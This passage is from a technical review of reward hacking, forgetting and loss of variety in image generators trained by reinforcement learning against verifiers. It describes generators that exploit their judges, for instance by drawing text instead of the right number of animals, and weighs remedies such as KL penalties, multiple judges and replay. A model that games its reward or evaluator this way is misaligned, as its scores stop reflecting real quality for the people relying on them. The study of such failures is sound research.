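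$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x_1)-\hat R(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the original generator draws 1,000 correct images of a prompt for every misleading one, and that correct images score 0.90 while misleading ones score 0.98. An accuracy test would barely detect the problem. Relative to correct images, misleading ones become 2.2 times as common with $\beta=0.1$ and about 2,981 times as common with $\beta=0.01$, where they outnumber correct images three to one.

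A pass-or-fail verifier gives the same score to correct and wrong images that it accepts, so their ratio does not change. This offers little protection on hard prompts, where the earlier calculations from error rates showed that most accepted images may already be wrong.

The generator must draw a misleading image before training can reinforce it. If one attempt in 1,000 produces such an image, about 2.4 per cent of groups of 24 will contain at least one. GRPO then gives that image a positive advantage, so similar images become slightly more common and appear in more groups. Exploitation can therefore start slowly and then accelerate.

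Training also makes the generator's images less like those used to test the verifier. He et al. point out that learned judges are accurate only near their training data, while rule-based judges check only a few attributes.

### Drawing the number instead of the animals

In an early case, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a vision-language model, LLaVA, as the judge. LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

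For prompts specifying a number of animals, the generator began to draw writing that loosely resembled the number. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number, so an image with the wrong count could receive a high reward. This weakness, in which words in a picture override what it shows, is called a typographic attack.

The paper gives examples of such exploitation but doesn't report how often it happens. Asking LLaVA a separate question about the number of turtles might not have helped, because the same writing could mislead it again. An object detector that counts turtles would probably have been harder to fool in this way.

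Reward hacking can happen even when the reward is measured correctly. In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, which a program can measure exactly. The generator eventually produced only noise, because the reward did not cover the other qualities that make a picture useful.

### What Janus-Pro learned from different rewards

A more systematic comparison comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro separately on four rewards for about 3,000 steps each:

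- Human Preference Score (HPS), a model of which images people prefer;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked these scores during training, along with several that the generator was not trained on. The main results for the 1-billion-parameter model were:

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical change in the images |
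|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic score | Object detection and match with the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simpler scenes centred on objects |
| ORM | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simpler scenes centred on objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear fall reported | Oversaturated colours |

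The paper plots the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterwards. Three broader measures (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently under any reward. The larger 7-billion-parameter model followed similar trends.

Distorted objects appeared under every reward. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out whether the judges noticed such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained visible distortions. A judge was correct if it gave the undistorted image the higher score:

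| Judge | Accuracy | Tied | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added artifact reward | 0.80 | 2 | 161 | 39 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 7 | 133 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 92 | 86 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 143 | 46 | 13 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 149 | 39 | 14 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 0 | 108 | 94 |

Accuracy counts a tie as half correct, so a judge that always ties scores 0.5. Grounding DINO tied on 71 per cent of the pairs and ORM on 74 per cent. When Grounding DINO did not tie, it scored the undistorted image higher in 46 of 59 pairs. Its main weakness is therefore that it usually gives distorted and undistorted objects the same score. Under GRPO, equal scores produce equal advantages, so training does not discourage the distortion. HPS never tied, but its accuracy was little better than chance.

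These results don't establish that training made distortions more common. On EvalAlign, a separate test that includes the realism of objects, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards. The rewards may have left existing distortions largely uncorrected while changing other aspects of the images.

### Better than before, despite the hacking

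WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, complicates the picture further. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, and the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt and for realism:

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 |
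| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.4420 | 0.5800 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.4780 | 0.5697 |

Hong and colleagues describe all four versions of the smaller model as hacked, but all four beat the untrained one on both measures. If the WISE scores represent true quality, none of them meets the strict definition of reward hacking. Training the larger model on HPS lowered both scores, and training it on the detector lowered realism. The larger model was better to begin with, so it may have had less room to improve and more quality to lose.

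GPT-4o is also a learned judge and could miss some of the same distortions. Still, the results indicate that at least part of the increase in reward was probably real. Training can improve a generator in some respects while it exploits the judge in others, and a single average does not separate the two effects.

### Adding a judge for distortions

Hong and colleagues developed an artifact reward that targets the faults the other judges missed. They ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

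Developing the instruction required only about 200 labelled images and no change to the model's weights. An automatic procedure repeatedly examined the images that the model misjudged under the current instruction, wrote revised instructions, and kept those that best predicted the human labels. The final instruction mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate surrealism.

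Adding this artifact reward raised the WISE realism score in every set-up. The score rose from 0.410 to 0.555 for the smaller model trained on Grounding DINO, and from 0.475 to 0.661 for the larger model trained on HPS. However, the larger model's consistency with the prompts improved only from 0.416 to 0.426, which was still below the untrained model's 0.434.

The accuracy of 0.80 may be an overestimate, because the paper does not say whether the 202 pairs were separate from the images used to choose the instruction. The new judge still preferred the distorted image in 39 pairs. With longer training, the generator could learn to produce images that exploit those errors, which would require another correction.

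### Penalising distance from the original generator

A KL penalty discourages changes that the judge's score does not justify. It works on any kind of exploitation, including kinds nobody has identified, but it also slows legitimate learning. He and colleagues measured this cost by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval's detector and rules as the reward. HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, provided a separate check:

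| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| KL penalty mainly on doubtful images | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with a bonus for varied images | 0.95 | 9.27 |

When the penalty applied to every image, the generator kept its HPSv3 score but learned composition more slowly. Flow-GRPO's earlier experiment reached 0.95 with a penalty after longer training, so 0.81 is not the upper limit.

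The selective penalty relies on disagreement between judges. Each judge ranks the images within a batch. If an image beats 95 per cent of the others on the training reward but only 20 and 30 per cent on two other judges, its doubt score is $0.95-0.25=0.70$. The penalty applies to the roughly one-tenth of images with the highest doubt scores. It recovered much of the lost HPSv3 score without lowering GenEval, although even the full method stayed below the original generator's HPSv3 score of 9.70.

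A counting test shows why a uniform penalty can be too restrictive. He and colleagues trained generators on prompts with one to nine objects and tested them on prompts with ten. Accuracy was 1 per cent before training, 9 per cent with a strong penalty, 28 per cent with no penalty and 38 per cent with the full selective method. The original generator almost never drew ten objects correctly, so staying close to it made the skill harder to learn.

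Their method also replaces the reference with the current generator from time to time. This keeps the penalty from blocking further progress, but it removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move from the original. If all the judges share a blind spot, each new reference can include some of the exploitation already learned.

When a generator is trained by passing gradients through the judge, another possible defence is to smooth the judge first. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this so that tiny changes to an image are less likely to produce large changes in its score. Smoothing would not help if the judge consistently gives high scores to images with a visible fault, such as text in place of the right number of animals.

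### Stopping before the images deteriorate

To avoid the worst effects, Black and colleagues manually chose the last saved version from each method before the images began to deteriorate, and used it for their examples. They cite previous work suggesting that KL penalties may have much the same effect as stopping early, but Flow-GRPO's results, described earlier, suggest otherwise.

Early stopping also requires someone to notice the deterioration. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple statistics could detect it. They trained a generator on four judges and drew 50 images for one prompt at regular intervals. Human experts saw damage caused by HPS from step 200, but neither the average scores nor their spread changed clearly at that point.

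The KL divergence of the scores from a reference distribution jumped at step 200 for all four judges, so it did not identify the cause. By step 300 it had fallen again for every judge, although the damage remained. An alarm based on this measure could work only if someone acted on the first jump.

Stopping training is also a limited remedy for a continual system, because it preserves a good version of the generator but ends the learning the system is for. If training resumes from that version with the same verifier and prompts, the generator may well learn the same exploit again.

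### Several judges and a limit for each prompt

Combining judges helps when an image that exploits one of them scores badly with another. In the Janus-Pro experiment, HPS and Grounding DINO together produced steadier results than either alone, but the oversaturated colours and distortions remained. Neither judge reliably penalised distortion, so adding their scores could not correct it.

Adding weak judges can make the results worse. Ba and colleagues measured how often a trained generator's image beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP, the two judges that best predicted human preferences. Training on HP alone achieved this for 36.2 per cent of images, compared with 29.5 per cent for the best weighted mixture of all four judges.

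Generators may learn to satisfy the verifier without satisfying the prompt partly because many methods use one target for every prompt. These methods minimise $C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$, where $R_k$ is judge $k$'s score, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is a constant. But the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts. If it is 0.95 for one prompt and 0.80 for another, pushing the second towards 0.95 may reward features that raise the score without improving the picture.

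The problem arises because this loss always rewards a higher score. The constant $C$ is not the cause, since changing it does not change the gradient. A score limit for each prompt gives training a point at which to stop.

To estimate these limits, Ba and colleagues generate 50 images per prompt before training and score them with every judge. They discard any image that another image matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one. For example, images scoring (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.9) both stay, but one scoring (0.6, 0.5) does not. The remaining scores form the prompt's Pareto frontier. Training then moves weaker images towards this frontier, using optimal transport to match images to targets so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

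Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also inspects the images for signs of exploitation. In the reported run, it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, returning to an earlier version of the generator each time. The remaining judges, ICT and HP, had predicted human preferences with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for HPS and 60 per cent for CLIP. The two least accurate judges therefore failed first, although CLIP, the less accurate of them, lasted longer than HPS.

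The complete system beat the original generator on both strong judges for 48.0 per cent of images. The separate parts contributed as follows:

| Version | Better on both strong judges | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt limits only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Fixed limits and removal of weak judges | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Complete system | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

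Prompt limits alone did slightly worse than ordinary training on HP. Removing weak judges doubled the share of images that improved on all four scores, so the limits do not account for most of the benefit. In its final stage, the complete system replaces the fixed limits with targets taken from the current generator's best images. This allows further progress, but it also lets the targets rise with any exploit that both remaining judges miss.

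People preferred the system's images to the original generator's in 76 per cent of comparisons, and to those of the generator trained on HP alone in 61 per cent. The paper describes a study with 300 prompts, but all seven reported win rates match a whole number of wins out of 93. If each rate comes from 93 comparisons, the 61 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and is only weak evidence of an advantage over training on HP alone.

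An itemised verifier already limits the score, since an image can at most satisfy every condition. Prompt-specific limits would matter more if the verifier returned confidences, because raising the confidence that there are four chickens from 0.95 to 0.99 may not improve a picture that already has four.

### Retraining the judge

A verifier that learns from the generator's new images could, in principle, correct its blind spots as the generator finds them, but whether it does depends on who labels those images.

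*IterComp* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) retrains its judges and generator together. It starts with three judges, one each for attributes, spatial relations and other relations. Experts ranked images from six generators for each of 3,500 prompts, which gave 52,500 pairs for training the judges. In each of three rounds, the generator trains on the judges' scores and produces a new image for each prompt. The judges then rank the new images among the existing ones and are trained on the enlarged rankings.

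The average T2I-CompBench score of the generator, Stable Diffusion XL, rose from 0.444 to 0.555, compared with 0.464 after training with a fixed preference model. Its aesthetic score also rose, so there was no obvious loss of quality. However, the judges had trained on 1,000 prompts for each of the two kinds of relation, and T2I-CompBench has only 1,000 of each, including its test prompts. Their training therefore suited this benchmark unusually well.

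IterComp is also weak evidence about reward hacking. After people ranked the original images, the judges ranked the new ones. If a judge wrongly ranks a misleading image near the top, the next round trains that judge to repeat the mistake. The paper does not test for this, and three rounds may be too few for the problem to appear.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use labels that do not come from the judge. They collect reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the trained generator's images score higher on average than the references, the researchers treat this as a warning of reward hacking and retrain the judge to score the references higher.

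With the preference model PickScore as the judge, people preferred this method's images to Flow-GRPO's in 70 per cent of comparisons, but some of PickScore's bias remained. Part of the gain may come from imitating Qwen-Image. The judge could learn to recognise Qwen-Image's style instead of the faults in the trained generator's images, and would then give a correct picture in an unfamiliar style a lower reward.

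For rule-based judges such as GenEval's, which the method does not retrain, Mao and colleagues add a reward for similarity to the reference image. Training with this reward and one for legible text produced images that won 85 per cent of aesthetic comparisons against Flow-GRPO. This result supports adding a different reward, but it does not test retraining the judge.

None of these remedies has solved reward hacking. *PAST* (August 2026) still describes it as unresolved in diffusion models trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes extra rewards during the intermediate denoising steps so that training depends less on the final score.

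### A fixed verifier and an unlimited number of attempts

SuperIntelliAgent combines a frozen verifier with a generator that keeps learning. A longer run gives the generator more chances to produce a rare image that the verifier wrongly accepts. One pass through GenEval's 553 prompts, with at most five attempts each, produces up to 2,765 images. If such an error occurs once in 100,000 attempts, the pass has less than a 3 per cent chance of including one. With 100 times as many images, the chance is about 94 per cent.

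The calculation assumes that the probability of a misleading image stays constant, but training can raise it. Once the verifier accepts a misleading image, the system may make it the winner of a preference pair and reuse that pair from the replay buffer. New prompts also expose weaknesses in the verifier that earlier ones did not.

An exploit may stop spreading if the generator learns to produce images that the verifier wrongly passes on the first attempt. SuperIntelliAgent creates a pair only when an image passes after an earlier one has failed, so a prompt whose first image passes produces no pairs. But the frozen verifier will not label the faulty images as failures, so nothing in the loop corrects what the generator has learned.

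None of the experiments described here followed a generator through a long stream of new prompts with a frozen itemised verifier. The reported GenEval run of SuperIntelliAgent apparently made only about 80 small updates, compared with roughly 3,000 steps in the Janus-Pro experiment. The claim that longer runs give generators more time to exploit the verifier is therefore an inference from how training works and from the collapse in shorter experiments.

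A direct test would have people check a random sample of accepted images at regular intervals, using the same mix of prompts each time. If the verifier's pass rate rose while the share of accepted images that people judged correct fell, the generator would be exploiting the verifier.

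## What is lost when a generator keeps training on its own judged images?

A generator can lose abilities or variety while keeping a high verifier score. It may forget an ability the verifier never checks, such as writing legible text in an image, and a test reveals this only if it covers that ability. Or it may still satisfy every prompt but draw nearly the same picture each time, so that "three black keys" always produces three antique keys on a white table. Any test that scores images one at a time can miss this loss of variety, because each image may be correct.

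### Side effects of training for one reward

*Reward Incremental Learning in Text-to-Image Generation* was the first paper to formally state the forgetting problem for generators trained on a sequence of rewards. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise a learned aesthetic score, which depends on the picture but not on its prompt, and tracked two other measures that the training did not target.

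CLIP compares an image with its prompt by turning both into vectors, and the CLIP score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real photographs. A recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the generated set ($g$) and the real set ($r$):

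$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID (lower is better) rises both when images look unnatural and when they cover a narrower range than the photographs, so it cannot distinguish between these two problems.

The table shows results after training for beauty alone, and after training for beauty, human preference and compressibility one after another. The three-reward rows are averages over all six training orders.

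| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | Human preference | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.23 | 0.259 | 25.77 | 71.5 |
| Beauty only, adapters | 6.07 | 0.257 | 22.74 | 85.5 |
| Beauty only, adapters and distillation | 6.03 | 0.267 | 25.76 | 79.4 |
| Three rewards, adapters | 5.62 | 0.258 | 19.76 | 130.9 |
| Three rewards, adapters and distillation | 5.55 | 0.277 | 24.42 | 86.0 |
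| Three generators trained separately, weights averaged | 5.56 | 0.275 | 25.23 | 86.2 |

Forgetting is again the best earlier score minus the final one, but here the earlier scores include the one from before training. For FID, where lower is better, it is the final score minus the best earlier one. When the generator was trained on beauty, then preference, then compressibility, its aesthetic score reached 6.07 and then fell to 4.98, which was lower than before any training. The forgetting was therefore 1.09.

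Giving each reward its own LoRA adapter did not prevent this. Freezing the earlier adapters keeps their weights fixed but doesn't protect the generator's output, because each new adapter changes the combined weights that produce it.

Distillation reduced the damage. As in D-OPCD, the teacher is a slow moving average of the generator being trained. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for differing from the teacher:

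$$R_t(x)-\lambda\,\|x-x_{\text{teacher}}\|^2,\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

Both copies start from the same almost finished image and run only the last denoising step, which adds about 2 per cent to the number of steps. In the order above, distillation reduced forgetting on the aesthetic score from 1.09 to 0.48. The distillation penalty can also limit learning. When the model trained on the aesthetic score last, after compressibility and preference, the score reached 5.77 with distillation and 7.23 without it.

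Averaging the weights of three separately trained generators worked about as well on most measures, though it compressed images less. Much of the damage may therefore come from training on rewards in sequence, with each round starting from an already altered generator.

In a verifier-driven loop the reward stays the same while the prompts change, so the most relevant results are those for beauty alone, which show that a single reward is enough to harm other qualities. An itemised verifier checks images against the prompt, so it should preserve the match with the text better than an aesthetic score does. It does not protect style, lighting or anything else its questions omit.

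### Why images from the current generator may cause less forgetting

Training data is on-policy if the model being trained has just produced it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, using language models and a robot controller. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty kept their old abilities almost intact, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

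Their explanation is that many different distributions of answers can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model. If a generator satisfies a prompt in one attempt out of five, keeping only the passing images moves its distribution by a KL divergence of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, which is the smallest possible for a distribution made up entirely of passing images. A fixed training set might instead contain only one type of correct picture, which the generator originally drew once in 1,000 attempts. Matching that set would require a divergence of $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, for the same verifier score.

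To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured what it had forgotten about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and the further-trained network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

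This would be useful in a continual system, because it is impossible to test every ability a generator might lose, but a copy of the original is enough to measure the divergence on current prompts. For a diffusion model, one could add noise to images that the original drew and compare the two models' predictions. A mismatch between the proof and the results weakens the theory slightly. The proof concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p_0)$, whereas the best predictor was the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|p)$. In the small network the two did almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.93 for the first and 0.96 for the reverse.

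*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) found a weaker link in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In one comparison, a model trained on its own earlier answers diverged less than one trained on another model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but forgot slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9). A large divergence is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a model can still forget when divergence is small.

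In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested how recently the training answers must have been generated to limit forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it trained on correct answers it had generated before training began, but 0.3 points with GRPO, which generates new answers for every update. In the Qwen models they tested this way, generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data, instead of at every step, was enough to avoid most of the forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference.

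### Do these findings carry over to image generators?

The evidence on KL divergence and fresh data comes from models that produce text or robot actions. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to images in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They taught a vision-language model 200 image classes in ten batches, with no access to earlier batches. Forgetting was substantial with both supervised fine-tuning (39.8 points on average) and GRPO (20.0 points).

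Lou and colleagues noticed that answers with the same reward could differ greatly in their drift, $D$, from the model's state before the current batch. They therefore added a bonus of $0.5\,e^{-20D}$, which favours answers closer to the earlier model. For example, two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.10 receive total rewards of 1.41 and 1.07. With this bonus and a steadier way of scaling the rewards, forgetting fell to 4.7 points. An ordinary KL penalty had only a modest effect.

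Forgetting was much smaller when the classes stayed the same and only the style of the pictures changed, for instance from photographs to drawings. On one such test, it was 1.3 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 with GRPO. A verifier-driven loop resembles this case in that its goal never changes. But a generator has to preserve everything it can draw, not just a limited set of answers like a model that names pictures.

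Results from image generators are less encouraging. In the Flow-GRPO experiment, image quality fell sharply without a KL penalty, even though every training image came from the current generator or a very recent version. Part of that fall may be reward hacking rather than forgetting. Either way, the finding that language models can do without the penalty evidently doesn't apply to every image generator.

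DPO on replayed images is further from the conditions that seem to protect language models from forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning when trained on pairs prepared in advance. Learning from failures as well as successes therefore gave no protection by itself. In a verifier-driven loop, the pairs come from the generator, but if the buffer keeps them all, as SuperIntelliAgent's does, a growing share comes from older versions of the generator. If every batch adds the same number of pairs and training samples them evenly, 6 per cent of the sampled pairs come from the latest version after 17 batches, and 1 per cent after 100.

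Even new pairs can pose a problem if the generator needed a critique to produce the winning image. It might almost never have drawn that image from the original prompt alone, so learning to do so could require a large change to the generator. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that collect data during training but learn from older versions' outputs. How much a generator forgets when trained with DPO on a buffer of such outputs remains an open question.

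### How repeated filtering narrows the range of images

Early work on models trained on their own output dealt mostly with unfiltered data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad and colleagues, 2024) as among the first papers to show that a model degrades severely when it trains only on its own samples. One cause is sampling error. If one image in 100 shows antique keys and the next round trains on 100 images, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows antique keys. A type of image that disappears this way may not return.

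Ferbach and colleagues asked what happens when someone selects the images first. In their model, the generator draws $K$ images, a judge picks one with a probability that increases with its reward $r$, and the next generator trains on the picks. With a very large $K$ and a generator that can fit any distribution, each round multiplies an image's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ rounds:

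$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$ gives the same solution. Repeating the selection therefore has the same effect as gradually removing the penalty, even if each round makes only a small change.

Over repeated rounds of training, small differences in reward become large differences in what the generator produces. Suppose the reward is the verifier's confidence, and correct pictures of four chickens score 0.98 from the side and 0.93 from above. The ratio of side views to views from above grows by a factor of 2.7 after 20 rounds and 148 after 100, even though both satisfy a prompt that doesn't specify a view.

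In the long run, only images with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. A strict pass-or-fail verifier gives every passing image the same reward, so in theory the generator keeps all the variety among them. The same is true of a graded score that counts the conditions an image meets, because all perfect images tie. Variety can be lost when the reward makes finer distinctions, such as the verifier's confidence or an added score for beauty, or when the verifier's errors are uneven. If a pass-or-fail verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct side views but only 80 per cent of correct views from above, ten rounds of filtering multiply the ratio of side views to views from above by 5.6.

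Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the expected value of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The improvement depends on differences in reward between samples, which it eventually eliminates.

They tested the theory on a generator of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator drew 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept based on a classifier's scores. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was drawing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, even though the reward did not specify a class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

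Unlike this model, DPO with a fixed reference and a fixed $\beta$ has a stable target, so longer training does not by itself weaken the penalty. Replacing the reference with the current generator from time to time brings back the cumulative effect. A loss with no reference lacks this stable target.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a generator's output within a single run. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) argues that, under GRPO, large differences in reward within a group can turn into excessive differences in probability. It proposes generating twice as many images as needed and training on a compact subset without the outliers. On a hard prompt, though, this could discard the only fully correct image.

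### When a verifier prevents collapse, and where it leads

Filtering can also keep a model from deteriorating. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The generated digits degraded badly without a verifier. Filtering with a verifier, which supplied information that the original 500 digits did not contain, made them clearer, and they eventually looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

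Their theory explains both the improvement and its limit, using linear regression in place of an image generator. The model estimates an unknown parameter $\theta^\star$ and generates new data from its estimate. The verifier has its own belief, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point $(x,y)$ only if it lies close enough to what that belief predicts:

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Filtering reduces the random error in the next estimate but pulls it towards $\theta_c$. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the limit.

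Suppose the true value is 2.0, the verifier's estimate is 2.3 and the model's estimate starts at 1.5. As training moves the model's estimate to 2.3, its error falls from 0.5 to zero and then rises to 0.3. A test halfway through would show a clear improvement. Similarly, if a generator's verifier accepts dark brown keys as black, training could improve the colours at first and then move them towards the verifier's incorrect standard for black.

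Yi's verifier gives only pass or fail, yet the model converges on a single point. Ferbach's theory predicts that all passing images survive. The results differ because Yi's regression model cannot copy the accepted data exactly. It fits a new line through the middle of the points, and removing the points farthest from $\theta_c$ shifts that middle a little in each round. A real generator lies somewhere between these two idealised cases, so a pass-or-fail rule probably slows narrowing but may not prevent it.

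*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating collapse, where quality plateaus below that of the first model, and preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. A stable verifier score is not enough to determine which has happened, since the score may hold steady while the images move away from real ones.

If the judge changes along with the generator, the outcome that training moves toward can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies preferences that shift with the model's output, and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse in variety as risks. Users' preferences could shift in the same way as they choose among a generator's increasingly similar pictures, and so could a verifier's judgments if its developers retrain it on those choices.

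### Replay, adapters, distillation and outside images

One study measured both losses in an image generator. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 five objects in turn, including a particular dog and a particular toy, from a few photographs each. Forgetting is the average fall in similarity between the generated images and the photographs. The Vendi score measures variety and, in its standard form, is the effective number of different images in a set, so identical pictures score 1. The thesis prints a different formula, so its values are best compared only with one another:

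| Method | Forgetting in points | Variety for the first object |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| 10 stored images | 13.6 | 1.17 |
| 480 compressed images, chosen at random | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| 480 compressed images, chosen for similarity to the current task | 18.5 | 1.10 |
| All objects trained together | 0.3 | 1.68 |

Both buffer sizes took up about 30 megabytes. Replaying a large random sample preserved the first object and nearly all of its variety. Replaying examples similar to the current task preserved both less well than no replay did. A verifier-driven system that replays old pairs resembling the newest prompts might have the same problem.

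The stored examples in that experiment were photographs of the right object. A buffer of judged images contains whatever the verifier accepted, so replay can preserve the verifier's mistakes along with the generator's skill. Replay also does not protect abilities that no prompt in the stream has exercised.

Adapters give more mixed results. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a large robot controller on one task after another with on-policy reinforcement learning and a single LoRA adapter. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 points. The drop was 78.7 points with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and 40.9 points when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Adding replay didn't help, and penalising changes to important weights lowered the final success rate from 81.2 to 66.1 per cent because the controller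 learned less. Controllers that produce movements by diffusion often needed tighter limits, such as a smaller adapter, so the recipe may not transfer directly to diffusion-based image generators.

Giving each task its own module and switching to the right one eliminated forgetting in the robot tests. But learning one task could then no longer improve performance on another, and choosing the right module required knowing the task. A prompt for three black keys on a fabric blanket involves counting, colour, texture and position at once, so no single module would be the right one.

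Distillation needs no old data and little computation, but how well it prevents forgetting depends on the teacher. A teacher that follows the trained generator can drift far from the original over a long stream, as DiffusionNFT's comparison copy can. Lou and colleagues tested a related method that used the model from the previous task as its teacher. It reduced forgetting from 39.8 to 26.8 points over ten tasks, but only from 41.9 to 40.4 when they split the same classes into 20 tasks.

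Mixing in outside images gives training a fixed anchor. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of each round's data real, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off. They also proved a limit on how far the generator can drift. If $s$ is the share of selected images in the training data and $\lambda=s/(1-s)$, then for $\lambda<1/(K-1)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

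The condition amounts to $s<1/K$, so when a judge picks one image in four, the guarantee holds only if selected images make up less than a quarter of the data. If they make up 10 per cent, the divergence cannot exceed 0.41. The guarantee therefore does not apply when there is only a small amount of outside data, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that such an amount failed to protect a generator when someone deliberately corrupted the selection.

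The anchor can be images from the original generator instead of photographs. The proof also holds when $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that generator, which can easily produce images for any number of ordinary prompts. Of the remedies here, this one seems best suited to a verifier-driven loop, because the added images can cover abilities and varieties missing from the stream. They also contain the original generator's mistakes, so they would slow learning if their prompts overlapped with the skills that the verifier's feedback is meant to improve. None of these studies tested this remedy with an itemised verifier.

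### A test that would measure both losses

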